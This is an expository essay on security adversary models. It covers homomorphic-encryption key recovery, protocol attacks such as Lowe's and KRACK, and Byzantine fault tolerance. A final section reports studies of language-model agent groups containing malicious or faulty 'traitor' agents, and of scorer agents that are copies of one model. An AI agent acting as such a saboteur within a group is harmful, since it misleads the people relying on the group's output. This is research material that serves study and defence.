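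Neither side has measured how often schemes fail. Koblitz and Menezes list 13 further types of protocol in which a faulty definition undermined a claimed proof, but they went looking for failures. Goldreich asserts that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and proofs, but gives no figures. I find Goldreich more convincing about how to design a scheme, and Koblitz and Menezes more convincing about how much to trust a finished one. The TLS proofs were useful as exact statements of what the protocol could resist, but Krawczyk assured users of more than his proof established.

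### When the attacker sees only the results

The definitions are still changing, even the weaker ones. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could upload encrypted records, and a cloud service could compute their average without seeing any of them. These schemes cannot satisfy IND-CCA2, because an attacker can always alter the challenge and learn from the decryption of the altered version, as with the doubled RSA secret. Their designers usually aimed for IND-CPA instead.

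One such scheme, CKKS, saves time by giving approximate answers. Encryption adds a little random noise, and decryption leaves it in the result. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this noise can give away the key. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair of numbers a and b, where

b = a·s + m + e

Here s is the secret key, m the message and e the noise. Let s = 12, a = 7, m = 5 and e = 1, so that b = as + m + e = 84 + 5 + 1 = 90. An attacker who knows m can calculate 90 − 5 = 85, which is 7s plus some unknown noise. With a real key, which is a long list of numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to remove that noise. But decryption returns m + e = 6, so an attacker who sees the result can calculate 90 − 6 = 84, which is exactly 7s, and find s = 12. With enough decrypted results, the attacker can solve for the whole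 of a real key.

Li and Micciancio recovered keys in seconds from all the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS. The attacker knows some inputs and the calculation, sees the published result, and tampers with nothing. In the hospital example, a researcher who legitimately requested one average might be able to decrypt every patient's record. CKKS satisfied IND-CPA, as its designers had claimed, but the IND-CPA attacker never sees a decrypted result.

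Li and Micciancio therefore defined a new attacker model, IND-CPA-D. The attacker can have messages encrypted, have calculations run on the ciphertexts, and see the results decrypted. The challenger tracks what each result would be for b = 0 and for b = 1, and decrypts it only if the two are the same, because otherwise the attacker could learn b from the decrypted result.

Li and Micciancio also claimed that schemes with exact answers were safe from this attacker, since he could calculate an exact result for himself. Their proof assumes that decryption almost never goes wrong, but most fast implementations tolerate occasional errors. *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit those errors. At his request, the challenger encrypts "true" if b = 0 and "false" if b = 1, then encrypts "false" whatever b is,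 and combines the two ciphertexts with AND. The result should be "false" in both cases, so the challenger will decrypt it. But if an error has turned the second "false" into "true", the result reveals b. If such an error has probability p, one attempt gives the attacker an advantage of p, and he can repeat it.

Cheon and colleagues recovered keys from the default version of one exact scheme in OpenFHE, a widely used library. Another library, TFHE-rs, had an error rate of about 2⁻⁴⁰. Waiting for a single error would have taken around 300 years on one processor thread, so they simulated the errors and recovered the whole key after 256 of them.

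The usual repair for CKKS is to add more noise to each result before releasing it, or to round it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes both methods, which make the result less accurate. How much noise is needed depends on how many results the attacker will see. Li and Micciancio showed that for any number k, some approximate scheme is secure if the attacker sees k decryptions but completely insecure if he sees k + 1. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) reported a lot of confusion about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application.

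More recent work specifies this attacker in greater detail. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) defines the game in SSProve, a system for checking proofs by computer, and sets an explicit limit on the number of decryptions. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) adapts the game to a system that computes only averages, so addition is the one calculation the attacker may request.

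## What can be proved against an attacker who controls the network?

Two people with an unbreakable cipher can still have an insecure conversation if an attacker can exploit their *protocol*, the fixed exchange of messages by which their computers check each other's identity and agree on keys. To prove that he can't, researchers usually assume that he controls the whole network. He can read, block, replay and alter any message, and send his own under any name, but he can't decrypt anything without the right key. Researchers call him the Dolev–Yao attacker, after the paper that first defined him mathematically, *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983).

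Real ciphers have flaws, as the previous section showed. Paulson (2022) argues in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that these can be ignored here because no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, and the attacks of interest bypass encryption.

### What the attacker can work out

In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key and sends it to him with her name attached unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the message with the named sender's public key and sending it back. An attacker intercepts Alice's message and replaces her name with his own. Bob then encrypts his reply with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read the message.

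The users can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encryption. Alice sends E_B(M, Alice), and Bob checks the name before he replies with E_A(M, Bob). Dolev and Yao prove that this version keeps M secret whatever Z does. They also show that adding a layer of encryption makes it insecure. Suppose Alice sends E_B(E_B(M), Alice) and Bob replies with E_A(E_A(M), Bob). Z copies the reply, attaches his own name, encrypts the result for Alice, and sends it to her as the start of a new conversation. Alice removes the layer Z added and finds his name. She then removes the next layer, as the protocol requires, and returns the contents encrypted for Z. Bob had added that second layer, so Z now has E_A(M). He repeats the process with E_A(M) and gets M. In the single-layer version, Alice would have removed only the layer Z added.

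Later researchers wrote the attacker's abilities as a list of deduction rules. Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, give the standard ones for pairing and encryption, where senc(x, k) means x encrypted with a shared key k:

| If the attacker has | he can derive |
|---|---|
| x and y | the pair ⟨x, y⟩ |
| ⟨x, y⟩ | x, and also y |
| x and k | senc(x, k) |
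| senc(x, k) and k | x |
| x and Bob's public key | E_B(x) |
| E_B(x) and Bob's private key | x |

The attacker may apply the rules in any order, as often as he likes. In Cortier and Kremer's example, he has seen ⟨k₁, k₂⟩, ⟨k₃, a⟩ and senc(n, ⟨k₁, k₃⟩). He takes k₁ from the first pair and k₃ from the second, pairs them to form the key ⟨k₁, k₃⟩, and decrypts the ciphertext to get n.

The attacker can do only what this table lists. The table has no rule for multiplication, so he cannot double an RSA secret by multiplying two numbers, as the attacker in the previous section did.

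### Three messages and an impostor

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity with public keys. It has seven messages, but four of them only fetch the public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three remain. Each side makes up a *nonce*, a random number for use in this conversation only. Let Alice's be 41 and Bob's be 73 (real ones are far too long to guess):

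1. Alice to Bob: E_B(41, Alice)
2. Bob to Alice: E_A(41, 73)
3. Alice to Bob: E_B(73)

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Alice sees 41 again she concludes that Bob is there. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so when 73 comes back Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. Both numbers should now be secret between them, and either could include them in later messages as proof of identity.

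Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how to fool Bob. The attacker, here called Ivan, is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when Alice chooses to contact him:

1. Alice to Ivan: E_I(41, Alice)
2. Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob: E_B(41, Alice)
3. Bob to Alice, intercepted by Ivan: E_A(41, 73)
4. Ivan to Alice, the same message: E_A(41, 73)
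5. Alice to Ivan: E_I(73)
6. Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob: E_B(73)

Ivan can't read Bob's message in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice. She decrypts it, finds the 41 she expects in Ivan's reply, and sends back 73 encrypted for Ivan. Bob then accepts 73 as proof that he has been talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can now ask for £1,000 to be moved from Alice's account to his own and include both secret numbers in the request.

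The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes E_A(Bob, 41, 73). Ivan can still forward it, but Alice expects Ivan's name and will stop when she finds Bob's.

Lowe cites a design rule, published in 1994 by Martín Abadi and Needham himself, that a message should name anyone whose identity it depends on. Needham and Schroeder had already followed this rule in part of their 1978 paper. In a companion protocol that uses shared keys, a server sends Alice a key for talking to Bob, and they insisted that the server's reply include Bob's name. Otherwise an intruder could change the name in Alice's request, and she would unknowingly talk to somebody else.

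### Did the 1978 authors assume that everyone was honest?

Lowe's attack requires a dishonest insider. If Alice never contacts anyone dishonest, Ivan gets no first message to pass on.

Needham and Schroeder already gave the outsider full control of the network. He can alter, copy, replay or invent messages on every communication path, a view they called extreme but "the only safe one". Needham (2000), in *Keynote Address*, recalled that he and Schroeder had assumed honest people and correct programs in a "thoroughly wicked" environment. He also remembered being quite explicit about this, but the 1978 paper is less clear. It gives each participant a secure computer and offers the protocols to those who "choose to communicate securely", and neither condition rules out a dishonest correspondent. The closest it comes to discussing one is a remark that outsiders would treat the clients of badly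 run key servers with caution "on a human level", which leaves participants to judge whom to trust.

Other researchers have largely accepted Needham's account. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, list two assumptions in the 1978 paper that designers no longer commonly make. One is that people try to communicate securely only with those they trust. The other is that old conversation keys stay secret. In 1981 Denning and Sacco showed that an intruder who obtains an old key can break the shared-key protocol. In that protocol, Alice forwards Bob an encrypted message containing their new key, and Bob cannot tell how old the message is. An intruder who has recorded the message and later obtained the key can resend the message, answer Bob's challenge, and pass as Alice. Anderson and Bond say the missing freshness guarantee was "not necessarily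 an attack", since the protocol's inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

Cortier and Kremer also say it is debatable whether Lowe found an attack, though they think the old assumption that users are honest has become untenable now that computers run malicious software and people connect to fraudulent sites. So the protocol probably did what its designers intended on a network whose users trusted one another. People later made the mistake of using or judging it as if it also protected against a dishonest user like Ivan.

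The idea of an insider also predates 1995. Dolev and Yao had made their saboteur "a legitimate user of the network" in 1983, and Z depends on this when he starts a conversation with Alice. But Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, report that until Lowe, analysts of the Needham–Schroeder protocol had always assumed the adversary was an outsider. Dolev and Yao's algorithms would not have caught the problem, because they only handle protocols whose users encrypt, decrypt, and add, check or delete names, and Bob's second message requires him to insert a fresh random number.

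### Searching every possible run

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe gave the protocol to FDR, a program that checks models of communicating processes, and it found the impersonation attack. FDR found no attack on a small system running the repaired protocol. Lowe then proved by hand that if this small system was secure, a system of any size was too.

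That extra proof was necessary because a network can carry any number of conversations, and some attacks need several at once. Cortier and Kremer explain that if the number of conversations is limited, an algorithm can always determine whether a secret is safe. Without a limit, secrecy is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer correctly for every protocol.

No program can always decide whether a protocol keeps a secret, because a protocol can act as a computer. Ramanujam and Suresh (2006) point out that the attacker can get honest participants to build longer and longer messages, which can hold complicated information. Liang and Verma prove undecidability with a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can only raise, lower and test two counters but can in principle calculate anything a real computer can. In outline, an encrypted message records the machine's current instruction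 and counter values. A participant who receives it carries out the instruction and sends back an updated record, and the attacker only has to deliver it to the next participant. If the machine reaches its stop instruction, a participant publishes the secret. A program that could always decide whether the secret was safe could also decide whether any such machine stops, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can do that.

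Real protocols rarely use their messages as memory. *Deciding Secrecy of Security Protocols for an Unbounded Number of Sessions* (D'Osualdo, Ong and Tiu, 2017) describes a class of protocols for which secrecy is decidable even with unlimited sessions, provided that messages stay below a given size. The class includes Needham and Schroeder's shared-key protocol.

The two best-known tools may sometimes run forever. ProVerif turns the protocol and the attacker's abilities into statements of the form "if the attacker has this, he can get that". Bob's part in the three-message protocol becomes "if the attacker has E_B(x, Alice), he can get E_A(x, 73)". ProVerif then combines the statements until it either derives the secret or can derive nothing new. It does not keep track of how often each step happens, so it covers an unlimited number of runs without listing them. As a result, it can also report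 an attack that could never happen. But if it reports that the secret is safe, the secret is safe in every run of the model.

Tamarin starts by assuming that a security property has failed, then works backward to find what must have happened earlier, until every possibility ends in a contradiction or one of them forms a complete attack. In *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher Protocol*, Reaz and Wunder (2024) value the attack listing because it shows designers what to fix, and note that an analyst can guide a difficult proof by hand.

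Both tools were used in the design of TLS 1.3. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modeled a draft in Tamarin, along with a planned feature that would let a server ask for the client's signature late in a session. They found an attack on the combination, in which the attacker ran one session with the client and another with the server and passed the client's signature from one to the other, much as Ivan passed on Bob's number. The following year they and Jonathan Hoyland analyzed a later draft and proved most of the goals its designers had stated, including that session keys stay secret even if someone later steals a long-term key. They also found that a client that signs late can't always tell whether the server has accepted the signature.

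### A true theorem and a broken Wi-Fi network

A device that joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2 exchanges four messages with the access point, the network's base station. The first two carry nonces, which each side uses to calculate a fresh session key. The device starts using the key when it receives the third message, and it sends the fourth to confirm that it has. In 2005 Changhua He and four colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the session key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

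In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack. The attacker blocks the device's confirmation, which is the fourth message of the WPA2 handshake, so the access point resends the third message and the device reinstalls the same key. This resets the counter that is supposed to make each packet's encryption different, so the device encrypts new packets with the same stream of numbers it used for old ones.

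Suppose the stream's first number is 87. The device XORs it with the letter H (code 72) in one packet and the letter A (code 65) in another, and sends 31 and 22. The attacker XORs these two numbers and gets 9, which is also 72 XOR 65, because the 87 cancels out. If he knows that the first packet began with H, he can calculate 9 XOR 72 = 65, the code for A. Some Android and Linux devices had a more serious flaw and installed a key made entirely of zeros.

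The 2005 theorem is still true, since the attacker never learns the session key or impersonates anyone in the handshake. But the proof did not rule out KRACK because its model of the device was incomplete. It covered the agreement on a key, but had no step for installing the key and no packet counter to reset. The attacker in the model was already strong enough to carry out KRACK, which only requires blocking and delaying messages.

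Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a Tamarin model of WPA2 that included the counters and the reinstallation, and proved that the patched protocol resists attacks of this kind.

### From symbols to real ciphers

Halpern and Pucella give an extreme example of what the deduction rules miss. In their "Duck-Duck-Goose" protocol, a participant sends out her secret key one bit at a time. Anybody listening would soon have the key, but the standard rules cannot express that he knows it. Halpern and Pucella also cite more realistic examples, protocols that are secure against a Dolev–Yao attacker but fail with particular ciphers, such as those based on XOR.

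Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on an early version of SSL that is impossible in a model where nobody can break a key. That version allowed both weak export ciphers and strong ones. The attacker breaks a weak session's key during the session, then poses as the client and opens a strong session with the server under the same key. The server requests a signature. The attacker forwards the request to the real client, which treats it as a routine reconnection and signs.

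In 2000 Abadi and Phillip Rogaway gave the first general conditions under which a symbolic proof also holds for a real cipher. They put a blank in place of each part of a message that a Dolev–Yao attacker can't decrypt. An attacker who sees senc(yes, k₁), senc(no, k₂) and k₂ can open only the second item, so the first becomes a blank. If "yes" were changed to "maybe", the message would look the same to him. They proved that when two messages look the same in this sense, no efficient attacker can tell the real versions apart, except with negligible advantage. The cipher must meet a strong form of the chosen-plaintext definition, under which it also hides the length of a message and the identity of the key that encrypted it.

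The messages must not contain an *encryption cycle* either, such as a key encrypted with itself. In the guessing game of the previous section, the attacker picks the two messages, so he cannot submit a secret key that he doesn't know. A cipher can therefore be secure in that game and still be unsafe when it encrypts its own key.

Abadi and Rogaway's attacker only listens. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) extended the link to an attacker who also interferes. They built a library of idealized operations that analysts can use much like the Dolev–Yao rules, and proved a real implementation of it secure against active attacks. They used the library to prove the Needham–Schroeder protocol secure with Lowe's repair. Lowe had conjectured that his version was safe except against attacks that exploit the encryption method. For example, if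 Ivan could alter a ciphertext he can't read, as the attacker in the previous section did with RSA, he might change Bob's name to his own inside the second message, which would defeat the repair.

CryptoVerif, a relative of ProVerif, works directly with the cryptographers' definitions, so it needs no translation. Reaz and Wunder note that it automates less of the work on large protocols.

### Can a protocol trust the computers at each end?

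In their guidelines, Rescorla and Korver assume almost the same attacker as Dolev and Yao, but they also assume that the computers at each end have not been compromised. Rescorla's book qualifies that assumption in two ways. A break-in at one machine should not expose a conversation between two others, and attackers may control machines that pose as legitimate participants, so users can count only on their own machines. This model therefore includes Ivan, and by its standard the 1978 protocol is broken.

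By the time Canetti and colleagues wrote in 2002, protocol analysts usually assumed a slightly stronger intruder, who may hold old session keys and have corrupt accomplices on the network but normally can't get the long-term keys. Arkko and Farrell called for a larger revision in their draft amendments. They considered the existing Internet model still valid but no longer sufficient, because users also need protection from endpoints that are compromised, malicious, or run by people whose interests differ from the users'.

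A protocol can do little to protect a message on a phone the attacker controls, but it can limit how many other messages he can read. Modern messaging apps keep changing keys and delete the old ones, so an attacker who steals today's keys can't read last month's messages. If the apps also mix fresh secrets into the new keys, he loses access to new messages once he no longer controls the phone. Analysts test such protocols by letting the attacker steal specific keys at specific times and working out which messages he can read.

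Recent designs must also withstand an attacker who records traffic now and decrypts it once he has a quantum computer, since such a computer would break the older public-key methods. An analyst can model this attacker by adding a deduction rule that derives a private key of the older kind from its public key. In 2024 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Charles Jacomme, Franziskus Kiefer and Rolfe Schmidt published an analysis of the post-quantum method that Signal uses to start a conversation. They noticed that even IND-CCA2, the strongest definition in the previous section, does not tie a ciphertext to one public key. With some encryption methods, an attacker who had stolen one of Bob's keys could have exploited this to expose conversations that relied on his other keys. The encryption method Signal used prevented this attack, and Signal tightened its specification.

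In 2025, Felix Linker, Ralf Sasse and David Basin published an analysis of PQ3, the protocol behind Apple's iMessage. PQ3 keeps adding new post-quantum secrets as a conversation continues, which creates loops of no fixed length that some researchers had believed Tamarin couldn't handle. They completed the proofs in Tamarin for an attacker who controls the network, has a quantum computer and can steal keys from the participants, and stated exactly which key thefts expose which messages. In October 2025, Signal announced a similar way of refreshing secrets and reported ProVerif models of the protocol and machine-checked proofs about its code. Proofs about the code cover some of what the WPA2 model left out, where keys were installed incorrectly after a correct key exchange.

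## What if parts of the system are themselves malicious?

The attacker in the previous section controls the network. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied nearly the opposite case, in which every message arrives intact but some computers send false information. A computer that may behave in any way, including maliciously, has a *Byzantine fault*. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retells the problem as a story about an army with traitors among its generals.

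Most failures are simpler than Byzantine faults. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah et al., 2025) defines a *crash* fault as a program stopping early and an *omission* fault as a program never sending a message it should have sent. In both cases, the other computers can still rely on the messages they do receive, but after a Byzantine fault they can't. Suppose several flight computers average the same altitude readings, and a broken sensor reports 10,000 feet to one computer and 12,000 to another. The two computers calculate different averages and may steer differently, though both work correctly.

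### Three generals and one traitor

In the story, a commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the one he sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants agree and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 gets the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He has to attack in the first case, because the commander is loyal, so he also attacks in the second. But in the second case Lieutenant 2 is loyal too, and by the same reasoning he must obey his own order and retreat, so the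 two loyal lieutenants act differently. Pease and colleagues proved that exchanging more messages doesn't help.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose somebody had a method that let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. A single traitor would control only three parts, which the method tolerates, so three generals could cope with one traitor after all. Since they can't, the method can't exist. The same argument rules out any group of 3f or fewer generals with f traitors, so the number of generals n must satisfy

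n ≥ 3f + 1

### Adding a fourth general

With four generals and one traitor, a single round of relaying is enough. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants. Each tells the other two what he received, then follows the majority of his three reports, counting a missing report as "retreat".

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from him and from the other loyal lieutenant, which outvotes anything the traitor says. If the commander is the traitor, he might send "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3:

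| | From the commander | From the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | Retreat | Attack, attack | Attack |

A traitorous commander can choose which order the loyal lieutenants follow, but he can't make them follow different orders. Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Four generals can tolerate one traitor by exchanging 9 messages, while seven can tolerate two by exchanging 156.

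### Signed orders

The traitors in these examples succeed by misreporting what somebody else said. If each general signs his orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent a "retreat" from a loyal commander. A traitorous commander can still sign two different orders, but the lieutenants show each other what they received, find his signature on both, and follow a default order. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures allow agreement with any number of traitors. Lamport's later notes give a minimum of 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones. A system needs that many if its users take the majority of its outputs, because the honest computers must then outnumber the faulty ones.

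If a signature only has to withstand random malfunctions, designers can compute it by multiplying the message by a secret number, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. They need real cryptography to withstand what the 1982 paper calls "malicious intelligence". Lamport complains that most people miss this distinction and reject signatures as requiring too much computation, even when the only danger is a broken circuit. He and his colleagues had mainly broken machines in mind, and NASA and a missile-defense agency helped fund both papers.

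### Agreement on the Internet

The generals' methods assume a known limit on how long a message can take, so that a general can tell when another has stayed silent. On the Internet, an attacker can slow down an honest computer until it looks faulty. In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which keeps several copies of a service, called replicas, in agreement. Message delays can stop PBFT from making progress, but they can't make honest replicas contradict each other.

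PBFT needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f malicious ones, even though its messages are authenticated. Since f of the n replicas may never reply, the protocol must be able to proceed with n − f replies. But the missing replies may be from honest, slow replicas, so up to f of the replies received may be from malicious ones. The remaining n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the malicious ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

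With four replicas, one acts as leader and proposes the next request to carry out. The replicas vote in two rounds and go ahead only when three of the four agree. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and won't vote for two different requests for the same place in the order. If the leader stalls, the others replace it. Castro and Liskov built a file server this way and found it only 3% slower than an ordinary server with no replicas.

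The number of computers needed to tolerate f faulty ones depends on the assumptions:

| Faults | Other assumptions | Computers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No firm limit on delays | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine | Known limit on delays, no signatures | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine | Known limit on delays, signatures | Any number (2f + 1 if users vote on outputs) |
| Byzantine | No firm limit on delays, signatures | 3f + 1 |

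### What do the traitors want?

The Byzantine model leaves the traitors' goals unspecified because its proofs cover every action they could take, whether the cause is sabotage, a bribed operator or a cracked component. A designer who uses the model can't fail by misjudging the attacker's motives, as the security engineer did with the stock trading account.

However, the designer must assume that at most f computers are faulty, and the protocol can't check this assumption. If two of four generals are traitors, the proof for one traitor doesn't apply.

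The proofs also cover only the properties they name. Mahe and colleagues simulated attacks on Hyperledger Fabric, a business blockchain system that only authorized computers can join. Their attacker stayed within the number of faults the protocols tolerate but could still put a chosen client's transactions at a disadvantage. The honest computers agreed on an order for the transactions, as the protocols guarantee, but the protocols don't guarantee that the order is fair. So the attacker's goals still matter when a designer decides what to prove.

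### Do computers fail independently?

Suppose each of four computers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.06%. If the 1% is instead the chance of hitting a bug in a program that all four run, all four fail together on 1% of days. An attacker who finds one flaw in the shared program can also take over all four. Castro and Liskov therefore advised giving each replica different software, a different administrator and a different password. The designers of the LOCKSS library system, discussed earlier, wanted at least four independently written versions for the same reason.

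Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

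Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, about 127 such inputs would have been expected, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

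Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees and checked for only one. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

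Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this, and that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion as theirs with 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own. They had never claimed that voting was useless. Individual programs averaged about 700 failures per million inputs, and voting groups of three averaged about 40. But their published failure counts imply that groups of three would have failed only about once per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who relied on that figure would have underestimated the failure rate about 40-fold.

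Independence is hard to measure where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. A common target for flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### Byzantine faults without a traitor

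In 2003 Kevin Driscoll and three colleagues described a fault that would have grounded an entire type of aircraft within days if engineers hadn't found a fix. In theory, the system had enough spare units to survive two Byzantine faults, but nobody had designed it to handle them. There were several incidents, and each disabled two or three supposedly independent units at once, although the calculated chance of even two failing together by coincidence was less than one in a trillion. The Space Shuttle had a similar problem in 2008, when a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to its four main computers caused all four to disagree, although none of them was broken.

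Cloud services have failed this way too. In July 2008, Amazon's S3 storage service went down for about eight hours. Single-bit errors had left a handful of internal messages readable but wrong, and the servers passed the false information to one another. Amazon checked customers' data for such errors but not these messages. In November 2020, a half-broken network switch at Cloudflare, an Internet services company, let one server reach a second but not a third. The three couldn't agree on a leader, and the company's control panel worked badly for more than six hours. Cloudflare called this a Byzantine failure, but lost messages alone could explain it, which would make it an omission fault.

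None of these incidents involved an attacker, so they show that Byzantine faults happen, but not how often anyone causes them on purpose.

### Participants who cheat for gain

Some participants cheat out of self-interest rather than malice. Suppose people back up their files on each other's computers. Each would save disk space by secretly discarding other people's files, and if everyone who did so counted as Byzantine, there might be far more than f Byzantine participants. In 2005 Amitanand Aiyer and five colleagues proposed the BAR model, which sorts participants into *Byzantine*, *altruistic* (those who follow the protocol regardless) and *rational* (those who break it when they benefit). The designer must make honesty the rational participants' best choice, for example by expelling anyone who provably cheats. The backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built tolerates any number of rational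 users, as long as the number of Byzantine users stays within a limit.

Unlike the Byzantine model, BAR requires the designer to say what the rational participants value. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational participants don't conspire, and count any who do as Byzantine.

The limits so far count participants, which is no protection on an open network where one person can pose as a million. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, counts computing power instead. Computers called miners compete to add *blocks* of transactions to a shared record, and honest miners accept the version that took the most work. To reverse a payment, an attacker must build a competing version and overtake them. If he has a share q of the power, less than half, and starts z blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is

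(q / (1 − q))ᶻ

An attacker with 10% of the computing power and six blocks to make up has a (1/9)⁶ chance of catching up, or about two in a million. With half the power or more, he is sure to catch up eventually.

An honest majority may not be enough if the miners are rational. In 2013 Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a group with more than a third of the computing power, and sometimes less, can earn more than its fair share by withholding blocks and releasing them at the right moment. Attackers can also rent computing power. In 2020 one rented enough to rewrite part of the record of Ethereum Classic, a smaller blockchain. The analysis firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker spent about $200,000 and stole $5.6 million.

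In Ethereum, the larger system from which that one split, participants have since 2022 deposited a *stake* of money and voted in proportion to it. A block becomes final once two-thirds of the stake supports it, and anyone who signs contradictory votes can lose part of their deposit. The limit is again one-third, but now of the stake, so an attacker can estimate the cost of exceeding it. Participants' failures may still not be independent. In May 2023, faults in widely used Ethereum software disabled so many participants that blocks twice temporarily stopped becoming final.

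### Can AI agents agree?

Developers now run groups of *agents*, language models that carry out tasks and exchange messages, and researchers have begun to test how these groups cope with faulty members. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and gave the group up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The larger model succeeded less often when its instructions mentioned that traitors might be present, even though none were (59.1% against 75.4%).

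Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents, and even one made the success rate collapse. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely agreed on a wrong number. These traitors were weaker than those in the Byzantine generals problem, because each had to send everyone the same message. Both models were small, so larger ones may do better. But a few lines of ordinary code could solve the version without traitors by having every agent choose the lowest starting number.

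Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents performed well with six malicious members, far beyond the one-third limit. But their "malicious" agents seem to have been mostly weaker models that made more mistakes. In one test, seven agents answered ten math questions each, and 44 of the 70 initial answers were correct. The one honest agent can account for at most ten of those, so the six "malicious" ones got at least 34 of their 60 right, which a traitor would not do. Math questions also differ from the generals' problem, because an agent can work out the answer itself, whereas a lieutenant can't work out what order the commander sent.

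*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) is more explicit, labeling its weak agents "non-adversarial Byzantine". Such tests are useful for learning how a group handles incompetent members, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a member that is trying to do harm.

Other designs depend on an honest majority. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), some agents score the others' answers, and the method for combining scores works only if most of the scorers are honest. This assumption is questionable if all the scorers are copies of one model, because something that misleads one copy may mislead the rest.

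*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough.

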